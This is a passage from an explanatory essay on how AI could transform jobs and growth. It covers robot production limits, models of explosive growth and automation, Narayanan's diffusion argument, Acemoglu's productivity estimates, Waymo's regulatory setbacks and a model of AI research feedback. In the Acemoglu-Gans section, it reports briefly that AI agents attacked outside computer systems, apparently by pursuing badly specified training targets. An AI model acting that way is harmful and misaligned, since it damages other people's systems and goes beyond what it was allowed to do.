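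Today's supply chains are far from that. Robot production doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, around thirty times current output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that robots that paid for themselves within months would attract enormous investment. This is a good reason to expect more gear factories, but they would still take time to build.

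Raw materials could run short later. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that covering an area equal to 2 percent of the oceans with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the amount geologists think deposits hold. They say industry could extract copper from poorer rock that is not worth processing today.

Governments could also slow growth by refusing permits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that only a few countries need to allow rapid growth, because those countries would soon have most of the world's industry and the others would feel great pressure to follow. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* similarly argues that competition makes restraint unstable, and estimates growth at roughly one doubling a year even under heavy regulation. These arguments are more persuasive about factories than about jobs, because a country could let robots build power stations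 as fast as possible and still require a human doctor to sign every prescription.

### Why job losses could come late and then suddenly

During the early steps, many people might keep jobs that AI could do, because computing power is scarce. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100,000 copies of an AI that can do any office job. An accountancy firm offers £40 an hour for each copy. The AI company reckons that using a copy for an hour of AI research is worth £200, because the research brings its next model closer. It therefore keeps the copies, and the accountants keep their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect AI labour to go "wherever returns are highest", and suggest that most of it may at first go into AI and other research.

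Better software then lets the same chips run a million copies, and later a hundred million. Extra copies doing research become less useful as they duplicate each other's work, until the company can earn more by having them serve customers. By then it has a system that can do nearly all office work, and enough copies to sell to nearly every office.

Competition could disrupt this sequence. AI companies need income to pay for their chips, and a company that kept its best system to itself might lose customers to a rival. Older models might also be cheap enough to sell and good enough to replace many clerks. Office jobs could therefore start to disappear well before the companies finished automating their research. Narayanan, who disputes Chace's avalanche, would also dispute this sudden ending.

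Manual jobs would probably last longer, but they could disappear just as abruptly. Suppose factories make 500,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year, and each robot does the work of five people. After five years the robots would do the work of about 78 million people, roughly 2 percent of the world's workers. That share would pass a third after nine years and 70 percent after ten. If production doubled only every three years, as it does now, the share after ten years would be between 2 and 3 percent. The speed of the industrial explosion therefore matters at least as much to manual workers as the date of the intelligence explosion.

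If events follow this course, unemployment statistics will give little warning. The unemployment rate could stay low while AI took over AI research, and might even fall as companies hired people to build data centres and robot factories. Better early indicators would be how much research AI companies have automated, how they divide their chips between research and customers, and how fast robot production is growing.

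This makes the view hard to test with employment figures. Its supporters expect low unemployment just before an intelligence explosion, but one would also expect it if AI were not very useful. The figures could still count against the view, because its predicted order would be wrong if tens of millions of people lost their livelihoods to AI while humans were still doing most AI research.

The order also depends on what governments do. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Although this prevents an intelligence explosion, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, so the economic transition comes years before superintelligence.

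## The view that broad automation transforms the economy without a sudden intelligence explosion

AI could transform the economy even if AI research never speeds itself up dramatically. Firms would pay to use AI for some of their work, and AI companies would spend that income on more chips and learn from the work. Their improved systems could then do more kinds of work. After years or decades, machines would do nearly all work and the economy would grow far faster than it does today.

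Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu hold this view. They worked on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil is now at Google DeepMind. In April 2025, Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became much more powerful, but farming, transport, finance, law and cities all changed at the same time, and those changes may have mattered as much. Erdil gave the example of the light bulb. The idea that a hot object glows is simple, but Thomas Edison had to test many materials to find a filament that worked. He then had to build power stations and lines, because American homes around 1880 had no electricity.

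### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson, who bet against Chace, described an earlier version of this view in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*. He divided human history into eras of roughly steady growth, using population as a stand-in for output in the earliest era.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up on the era before | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
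| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 |

Hanson wrote that another jump of similar size would make the world economy double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But his own figures give longer times, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60). Judging by the number of doublings in each era, he thought the next jump might already be overdue, while a comparison with the growth of animal brains suggested about 2075. Two past jumps are very little evidence for a pattern, though they show that the world's growth rate can change abruptly.

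His explanation of what could cause another jump is more useful. Mining, energy and construction each make up only a small part of a rich economy, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them would not raise overall growth by much. Human labour is different, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Hanson expected the replacement for it to be computer copies of human brains. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. He gave three reasons why growth would then speed up:

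- Factories can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can raise a human one.
- The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of workers would fall at that faster rate too.
- A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on improving them.

Broad automation could transform the economy even if machines never become cleverer than people or improve themselves. The argument applies to any worker that firms can copy cheaply, so it doesn't depend on AI systems being copies of brains, which today's leading systems are not. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading AI agent at once. If each copy did one person's work, they would equal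 roughly 1 to 5 percent of the world's workers.

Hanson doubted that a small group could pull away from everyone else by improving its own tools. His main example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help his team build still better ones. In 1968 the team amazed the computing world with a demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his team's results did too little to improve its own abilities. The example is a weak guide to automated AI research, because Engelbart's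 tools helped his researchers but could not replace or multiply them.

### How growth could become explosive

A standard formula shows why manufactured workers would matter so much:

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is 0.4, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 32 percent. Each further doubling costs twice as much as the last and adds the same 32 percent, until all the economy's savings go on replacing worn-out equipment. Doubling capital and labour together would double output, but no economy can double its workforce at will.

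Now suppose firms can buy machine workers that do anything a person can. Savings can then pay for labour as well as equipment. Once machine workers greatly outnumber human ones, doubling total capital, including the machine workers, doubles output. Output per unit of capital therefore stops falling as capital builds up. If the economy saves a fixed share of its output each year and a fixed share of its capital wears out, then:

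growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

With a saving rate of 25 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and output per unit of capital of 1/3, growth is about 3 percent a year. If output per unit of capital rises to 1.5, growth is about 32 percent a year, enough to count as explosive.

The jump from 1/3 to 1.5 depends largely on how much machine workers cost. Suppose α is 0.4, technology stays as it is, and a person produces £100,000 of output a year. The ratio is then 1/3 if a machine worker costs about £100,000, and 1.5 if it costs about £8,000. Explosive growth therefore requires machine workers to be cheap as well as capable.

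The example also assumes that machine workers last as long as buildings. If chips and robots wore out or became obsolete fast enough to raise average depreciation to 20 percent, growth would be about 17 percent instead of 32. The formula leaves out any remaining bottleneck tasks, as well as land and raw materials, which an economy cannot multiply by saving more. On the other hand, it holds technology fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu expect a larger economy to improve technology faster, which would keep growth accelerating, because firms learn by producing more and can afford more specialists and research.

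They compare this with China, whose economy grew by more than 10 percent a year for long periods as it built up capital and adopted new technology, but without a huge increase in its workforce. With AI, they expect capital and the workforce to grow together, which would make growth much faster than China's.

### Training machines through ordinary work

The growth formula assumes that machines can do all jobs. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the MIT economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia model how machines might learn to do them.

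In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines get better at a task as data about it accumulates, and doing the task produces that data. When an accountant resolves a difficult tax case, for example, the record can help train a machine. Firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The data never goes out of date, but each extra piece helps less than the one before. η measures how strongly a machine's productivity responds to more data. When η is 0.2, doubling the data makes a machine about 15 percent more productive.

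In the simplest version, data about one task helps only with that task. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is no higher than 1/η, which is 5 in this example, firms still need the tasks that machines do badly, so they keep producing them and data on those tasks builds up. The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, and wages rise at first and then level off. If the elasticity is higher, and machines gain much more from data in some tasks than in others, firms concentrate on what machines already do well. People then keep some tasks permanently, and their wages grow without limit.

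If data about one task also helps with others, and these links connect every task to every other, automation becomes nearly complete regardless of the elasticity. Computer scientists still disagree about how far AI can transfer skills from one kind of work to another.

The last stretch of automation could be slow. With a fixed stock of machinery and η at 0.2, elapsed time must grow about 16-fold for the human share of tasks to halve. If people did 10 percent of tasks ten years into this slow phase, they would do 5 percent 160 years into it. If households can save and invest in more machinery, however, machines take over all tasks within a finite time and growth becomes explosive. Farboodi, Koh and Xia derive this result by assuming that all tasks are alike.

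Even then, wages level off rather than collapse. Workers' share of national income would shrink almost to nothing, but most adults might still be able to live by their work. Explosive growth could therefore happen without the economic transition. This is a weak basis for optimism about jobs, though, because the model leaves out unemployment and land, and land could make housing unaffordable for people on flat wages.

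### Paying for automation without workers' savings

Automation also needs money, and some of it comes from the savings of the workers that machines will replace. If wages fell too quickly, those savings could run out before the machines were finished. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when automation could continue without workers' savings. They treat AI workers as "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which investors can own and multiply like machinery. They define "breakaway" as the point when savings from the income of capital and artificial labour can pay for maintaining the system and automating more tasks.

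Suppose national income is £100 billion and automation requires £15 billion of investment a year. Workers receive £60 billion and save 10 percent of it, or £6 billion. Owners receive £40 billion and save 30 percent, or £12 billion, so automation still depends on £3 billion of the workers' savings. If the owners' income later rises to £55 billion, they save £16.5 billion, which is enough to fund the investment without the workers' savings.

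This could happen even if automation reduced total income slightly. If income fell to £95 billion but owners received £54 billion of it, they would still save £16.2 billion. Breakaway lasts only if each further step in automation adds at least as much to these savings as to the investment bill.

Breakaway can therefore happen while people still do many tasks, and a highly automated economy might not have reached it. Breakaway's effect on workers depends on how easily artificial labour replaces them. If α is 0.4, adding artificial labour raises total wages when the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 2.5, and lowers them when it is above that.

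Edhan and Hellman also model jobs as bundles of tasks, and assume that an employer needs a person until machines can do every essential task. Suppose each job has ten essential tasks, drawn at random. When machines can do 90 percent of all tasks, about 65 percent of jobs still need a person, but that share falls to about 10 percent when machines can do 99 percent of tasks. Most jobs could therefore survive until late in automation and then disappear quickly. Total wages could fall towards zero while the few people still in work earned as much as before, or more.

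The model gives conditions for breakaway but does not predict when it would happen. Edhan and Hellman assume that people save a fixed share of each kind of income and that automation has a minimum pace set outside the model. Output depends only on what the economy can produce, so the loss of customers that worries Cai cannot occur in the model.

### Ordinary work or research

In 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI would contribute more to growth by doing ordinary work than by doing research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attributed only about a fifth of that growth to public and private research, about half to giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. Employers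 also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

These figures probably understate the role of research, since much of the new equipment was worth buying only because somebody had invented it. When Patel put a similar point to them, Erdil and Besiroglu replied that invention and production happen together. Nobody in 2005 had a design for the solar panels of 2025. Manufacturers improved the panels while making them, helped by progress in other industries. This answer works well for solar panels but less well for software, which companies can improve without building a new factory.

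Erdil and Barnett also argued that research would be hard to automate. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important, which include handling toxic materials safely. They concluded that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. That may be right for medicine, but AI research is closer to mathematics than to laboratory work and could be an early exception.

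Even fully automated AI research might not cause an explosion, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch AI calculates that if the elasticity between thinking and experiments in AI research were the same, a software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Erdil and Barnett admitted that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

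### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

In the April 2025 interview, Erdil expected AI that could do every remote job around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. They pointed out that AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years, while the computing power used to train it grew about a thousandfold each time. Developers could increase that power by perhaps another 1,000 to 10,000 times before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable part of the world's output. Abilities that needed more would have to wait for a larger economy. Patel said at the time that the two men were convinced explosive growth would come but did not find an intelligence explosion plausible.

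By 27 November 2026, when Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed their forecasts with Patel, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He now gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that within three years AI would set off a software explosion using a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. He expects AI's present weaknesses, such as its need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI takes over AI research. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of that. If Kokotajlo is right, AI will not need years of workplace experience before it can do ordinary jobs.

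The two agreed on a lot, though Patel had expected a debate. Neither thought their odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 were hugely different. They said that the world needs a sensible plan either way, and that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Erdil still thought it was too early to pause AI development.

Erdil now expects some AI capabilities much sooner than he once did. In 2025 he thought AI was still very far from being able to play an unfamiliar video game from the online shop Steam. He now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Besiroglu said in 2025 that seeing AI finish a new game of this kind would substantially change his mind about how soon AI could match people.

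### Why job losses and growth would rise together

If broad automation drives growth, the same decisions cause both growth and job losses. When a firm replaces paid work with cheaper machines, it can produce more with the same spending, and more of its income goes to owners who can invest in further machines. Erdil and Barnett therefore expected several waves of job losses before growth became explosive. These waves would change public opinion about AI long before the fastest growth began. Employment figures should give a much earlier warning than they would if AI companies automated their own research first.

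Displaced workers might still do well for a time. Besiroglu thinks wages could stay very high for a while, and many Americans own homes or pension funds that would gain value. People without such assets would depend entirely on finding other work.

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson pictured tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. Machines take over the flooded tasks, but they can make the tasks still above water more valuable. For example, mass-produced cars in the 1920s raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands. If many jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small rise could flood them all at once. In Hanson's later reply to Chace, each doubling of computing power removes a similar number of jobs, which assumes a steady slope with no such plateau. If machines eventually took over every task, he expected wages to fall too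 low for most people to live on.

### Limits on the whole economy

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt a software explosion because better software is of little use without more chips and data. The same reasoning could count against explosive growth, since an economy full of machine workers would still need land, minerals and building permits. Erdil answers that human labour has been the most important limit, because machines have not replaced it well. Removing that limit would let the economy expand its other inputs too. This argument is persuasive for chips and factories, which machines can build, but less so for land and permits.

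He thinks people overestimate how much regulation would slow things down because they are thinking of housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where the benefits were much smaller. He expects that some countries will let AI spread widely and will grow faster than the rest. Job losses might then differ as much between countries as between occupations.

Patel suggested that explosive growth might not need the whole economy. Robot factories in a desert could build more robot factories while everything else stayed much the same. Erdil found this more plausible than a software explosion, but he expects expanding within the existing economy to be cheaper, because the chip industry depends on suppliers all over the world and AI companies collect useful data when many people use their systems. A separate robot economy could grow very fast while most people kept their jobs, at least for a time,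 whereas broad automation would put those jobs at risk from the start.

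## The view that both changes will be gradual

Chace, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the order of events, but all three treat machines' abilities as the main thing to forecast. Others think the longest delay will come after machines can do the work. They distinguish AI's abilities in the laboratory from its effects on the economy, which depend on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into ordinary use by firms and households. Electricity took decades to diffuse, and they expect AI to take decades too.

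Arvind Narayanan made this case in detail on 9 July 2026, in a keynote to a large machine learning conference in Seoul. He and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a phrase people often misunderstand. The two men expect AI to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they expect the change to take a long time.

### From the laboratory to reorganised work

Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn them into products, early users learn how to work with the products, and finally organisations restructure. Software engineering has gone furthest. Language models became useful to programmers when companies built coding agents around them, and programmers then spent a year or so learning which ways of using agents produce reliable software. He says the fourth stage has hardly begun even in this field.

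The first stage is moving fast, but the second can fail even when the technology works. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, gives an example in a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026; roughly, "Nobel Laureate: If We Develop It Well, AI Won't Threaten Our Jobs"). In 1997 the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking already recognised speech with 95 percent accuracy, but consumers got almost nothing from it for the next twenty years because of corporate takeovers, poor market fit and compatibility problems.

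In the third stage, the main obstacle is reliability. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at 70 percent of tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 70 percent, a firm can give it those tasks and keep people for the rest. If it fails at random, someone has to check everything. Narayanan and his team found that none of the agent benchmarks they examined distinguished between these two cases. They then measured how consistent agents are, how well they handle small changes, whether they can detect their own failures, and how much damage those failures do. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

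The fourth stage is the slowest. Early factories had one large steam engine, and belts and gears carried its power around the building. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the steam engine with electric power, which did not work well. They took 40 years to learn that they could send electricity wherever a machine needed it and so lay out the factory around an assembly line. They also had to train, hire and dismiss workers differently. Nobody could have looked up the right arrangement in advance, and Narayanan thinks the same is true of AI today.

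### Why no laboratory milestone would suddenly end work

Narayanan concedes a good deal to people who expect an intelligence explosion. He believes AI companies are serious about *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that builds its own successor, and can achieve it in the laboratory. He also says his framework holds "unless and until" something like this makes the future unlike the past.

He denies that the rest would follow automatically. A company might announce self-improvement because its model had proposed thousands of small design changes, tested them and kept the ones that worked. Researchers have had simpler software of this kind for years. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who work on AI would be a far larger achievement. Narayanan expects automated trial and error to make AI faster and more efficient, because a computer can check speed and efficiency,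 but to do much less for creativity, which nobody knows how to test. He said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that lead to great discoveries. That is hard to reconcile with the Millennium Prize proof that changed Patel's mind, though mathematics is also the field where checking is easiest.

His most surprising claim is that AI may already be capable enough to transform the economy. The remaining barriers are mostly outside the laboratory. Firms have to connect AI to their existing systems, professionals have to pass on knowledge they never wrote down, and governments have to change rules that forbid some uses. People would still remove these barriers over a couple of decades if AI stopped improving tomorrow. He rejects Chace's avalanche because even an enormous improvement in AI tomorrow would leave the barriers in place.

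This argument has two weak points. First, reliability depends partly on the model, so a laboratory could remove the barrier that users complain about most by improving the model. Second, AI might be able to redesign an office, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory. The 40-year delay, though good evidence of how fast people reorganise their work, is therefore much weaker evidence of how fast machines could do it for them.

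Like critics of the technology explosion, Narayanan points to clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. Trials delay cures more than job losses, because an employer can replace an accounts clerk without one. The risk of expensive mistakes and the trouble of reorganising the office protect the clerk's job instead.

His forecast is partly a hope that governments will prevent AI from owning companies and hiring and firing people. He says a world where AI did these things would be dystopian even if the AI did exactly what its makers intended.

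### The work Narayanan expects to remain

Narayanan divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Writing and fixing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, an engineer could finish only one and a half times as much as before. He argues that the other two parts are growing because there is now more code to plan and check.

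He expects more people to work like crane operators, controlling a machine that does the heavy lifting. In AI research, effort is moving from building systems to evaluating them, which needs judgement about what a good result would be. He compares this to the change from rowing boats to ships with engines, when specialists in steering and navigation replaced rowers.

But a cargo ship with a crew of twenty carries more than thousands of rowers could, so the comparison shows that some human roles survive, not that there will be enough of them. To argue that there will be enough, Narayanan relies on demand. Programming tools have improved about tenfold several times over, yet the number of software engineers has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 because people wanted so much more software. He says that radiologists have also become more numerous and that translators have roughly held their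 numbers, although AI translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago. Demand would not protect the insurance claims handlers in the earlier example in the same way.

### How Acemoglu reached his small number

Acemoglu's best-known forecast, from 2024, is that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.07 percentage points a year for ten years. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplied four numbers:

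productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of the value

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both calculations.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
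| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The gap comes from three differences that multiply together. Aghion and Bunel's first number is three times Acemoglu's, their second is about twice his, and their third is one and a half times his.

Acemoglu's first two numbers now look too low. The 20 percent came from a study of what GPT-4 could do in principle, and the 23 percent from a study of computer vision, a different technology from language models. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) puts the exposed share of labour income at 40 percent, almost twice his figure. Changing that share alone would raise his result to only a little over 1 percent in ten years.

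His figure for the cost saving has held up better. The experiments he relied on, from 2022 and 2023, found that AI let people finish tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. According to *AI Economics* (2026), conversations with Anthropic's Claude from late 2025 suggest 9 to 12 times. But people bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and a conversation leaves out much of the checking and rework that follow. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used trials inside companies and started from gains of 35 to 57 percent per task. His 27 percent cost saving means about 37 percent more work for the same money, which is within that range.

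The larger problem is that the calculation covers ten years but assumes AI's abilities stay as they were near the start. Korinek and colleagues instead let both the range of tasks AI can do and its use grow until 2030. In their three scenarios, total productivity rises by 0.7, 3.1 or 13.4 percent over six years. The lowest of these is about the same as Acemoglu's result for ten years.

Acemoglu has hardly changed his view. He told Fortune (2026) in June that he expected a gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. His July essay argues that AI is still far from reliable and general enough to do whole jobs. This claim is stronger than Narayanan's because it depends on AI's limitations as well as on firms adopting it slowly, and new models could disprove it much sooner.

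### Acemoglu and Gans

In October 2026 Acemoglu posted daily questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects both sides. The first question was whether the danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", and Acemoglu chose the second. AI agents had recently attacked outside computer systems, and he suspected they were simply following training targets that nobody could specify fully. He called the result a "brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more of it.

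Gans replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have long worried about. This is right, and it matters for jobs as well as safety. An agent that pursues the wrong target with great skill could be useless to a careful employer today and very useful once someone corrects the target, so the recent failures are weak evidence of how capable it will become.

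Gans and Acemoglu disagreed most about what to do about AI. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu wants to confine its use to safe areas. Gans objects that this would leave experimenting to a few insiders, and that nobody would have discovered most of today's uses under such a rule. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with badly behaved people. Acemoglu also argued that if AI matters half as much as its makers say, democratic institutions should decide its direction rather than experts.

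The outcome of this dispute matters to the forecast because diffusion would be slower under restrictions than under free experimentation. Someone who predicts gradual change from the history of electricity is also assuming something about which policy will be adopted.

### Why Autor and Gimbel expect work to persist

On 28 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* asked David Autor, Martha Gimbel and Anton Korinek whether an AI jobs apocalypse is coming. Autor, a labour economist at MIT, answered that technology automates some work, complements other work and creates new kinds. The MIT News article *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* quotes him as doubting a future in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value".

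How automation affects a worker depends on which tasks it replaces. In a 2025 paper, Autor and Neil Thompson found that automating an occupation's less expert tasks makes the remaining job more skilled and better paid, while automating the expert tasks does the reverse. If software fills in a nurse's forms, the nurse has more time for nursing. If it makes the diagnoses instead, the hospital can hire someone at lower pay to do the forms. Autor, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have argued for building AI that takes over the less expert tasks. Conversable Economist (2026) contrasts this kind of AI with the technology that replaced telephone switchboard operators outright.

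Historical evidence supports the claim about new work, but the more recent evidence is weaker. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but grew at only about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017.

Autor's argument does not depend on AI spreading slowly. If AI keeps making human skill more valuable, it can spread quickly without ending most people's ability to earn a living. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil groups Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu as "the patient" but puts Autor, with an asterisk, among "the excited".

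Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, thinks the pressing question is how painful the shock will be. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reports that many economists share her focus on the transition. They note that up to 70 percent of jobs may be exposed to AI in some way, but most jobs mix tasks AI can do reliably with others it can't.

Job losses from AI would cause much less hardship if they were spread over many years. In the 2010s, about 0.84 percent of Americans in office, professional and sales jobs became unemployed in a typical month, or roughly 10 percent a year. If AI eliminated half of all such jobs over twenty years, about 2.5 percent of the original jobs would disappear each year, well within the usual turnover. If it took only two years, the rate would be 25 percent a year, and most of the people who lost their jobs would be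 looking for work at the same time.

### Driverless cars

Driving is a useful test because machines have been able to do it for some time. The American company Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the cars give more than half a million rides a week.

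This is a large business, but it does only a small part of the work of driving. If a full-time driver gives 100 rides a week, Waymo's cars do the work of about 5,000 drivers. That is 0.1 percent of the five million professional drivers, almost all of whom Chace imagined would be out of work in 2025.

Regulators take time to approve driverless vehicles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a much larger area for Waymo on 21 November 2025, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo said it would carry its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. But it also needed the California Public Utilities Commission to accept its passenger safety plan, and the commission's approval letter, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), is dated 14 August. Approval took longer for heavy lorries.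 California first allowed driverless testing in 2018, but did not open its roads to driverless vehicles of more than about four and a half tonnes until April 2026, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Regulators can also take permission away. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides on 12 November 2025. On 11 November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that they had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. It then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply.

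A good average record did not keep Waymo's freeway service running, because regulators also care about the kind of mistake a machine makes. When a human driver drives into roadworks, the police deal with one driver. Waymo's cars share their software, so the same fault may be in all of them, and the company withdrew the whole fleet from freeways at once. An employer who replaces a department with copies of one AI agent runs a similar risk.

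### Whether AI agents could install themselves

Cars are a favourable example for people who expect slow change, because someone has to build each one, fit it with sensors and clean it, and a mistake can kill. Software needs no manufacturing, and a capable AI agent could do much of its own installation. It could read a firm's manuals, write the code that connects it to the accounts system, watch how staff handle unusual cases and propose a new way to organise the office. Machines would then do much of the work in Narayanan's fourth stage. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects larger effects than most of his colleagues, has said of AI's spread, "I don't think it's going to be decades this time."

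AI could spread even if established firms don't reorganise, because new firms could build around it from the start and take their customers. Tawil lists competition from such "AI-first" businesses among the reasons some people expect layoffs to accelerate.

An agent still cannot give itself permission to see patients' records, or accept legal responsibility if it deletes them. The reply is therefore most convincing for unregulated work where mistakes do little harm, such as marketing copy or internal software, and least convincing for hospitals and banks.

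Adoption figures so far show that AI has spread to many firms but is used for little of their work. In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, 18 percent of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 percent, because larger firms were more likely to use it. Most users had given it only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 people were actually using AI for tasks that make up about 14 percent of work, but only about a tenth of the times they did those tasks. These estimates imply that AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work.

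Such a low figure fits slow diffusion, but it also fits the start of a rapid rise, especially since some of the data predate the best current agents. About three quarters of the use of Claude through other companies' software already appears to involve handing over a whole task, compared with about half of the use in the chat app. If agents begin to install themselves, the clearest sign will be that firms that already have AI give it many more tasks. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, the 1.4 percent grows by about a third each year and reaches 4 percent by 2030. In their extreme scenario, it more than doubles each year and reaches 30 percent by then.

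## Whether AI that does AI research speeds itself up

Kokotajlo and Patel expect an intelligence explosion within a few years, while Erdil thinks one is much less likely. They disagree about what would happen once AI took over AI research. Economists have a simple model for weighing AI's growing ability to do research against the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### The feedback model

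Let A be the quality of a company's AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. Let E be research effort, whether from people or machines. Leaving out a constant, the model is:

improvement in A per year = A^(1−β) × E^λ

This has the same form as MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for technology as a whole. λ again measures how well effort adds up, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

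While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once machines do all of it, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The model then becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the *returns to research*. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and growth accelerates if it is greater than one.

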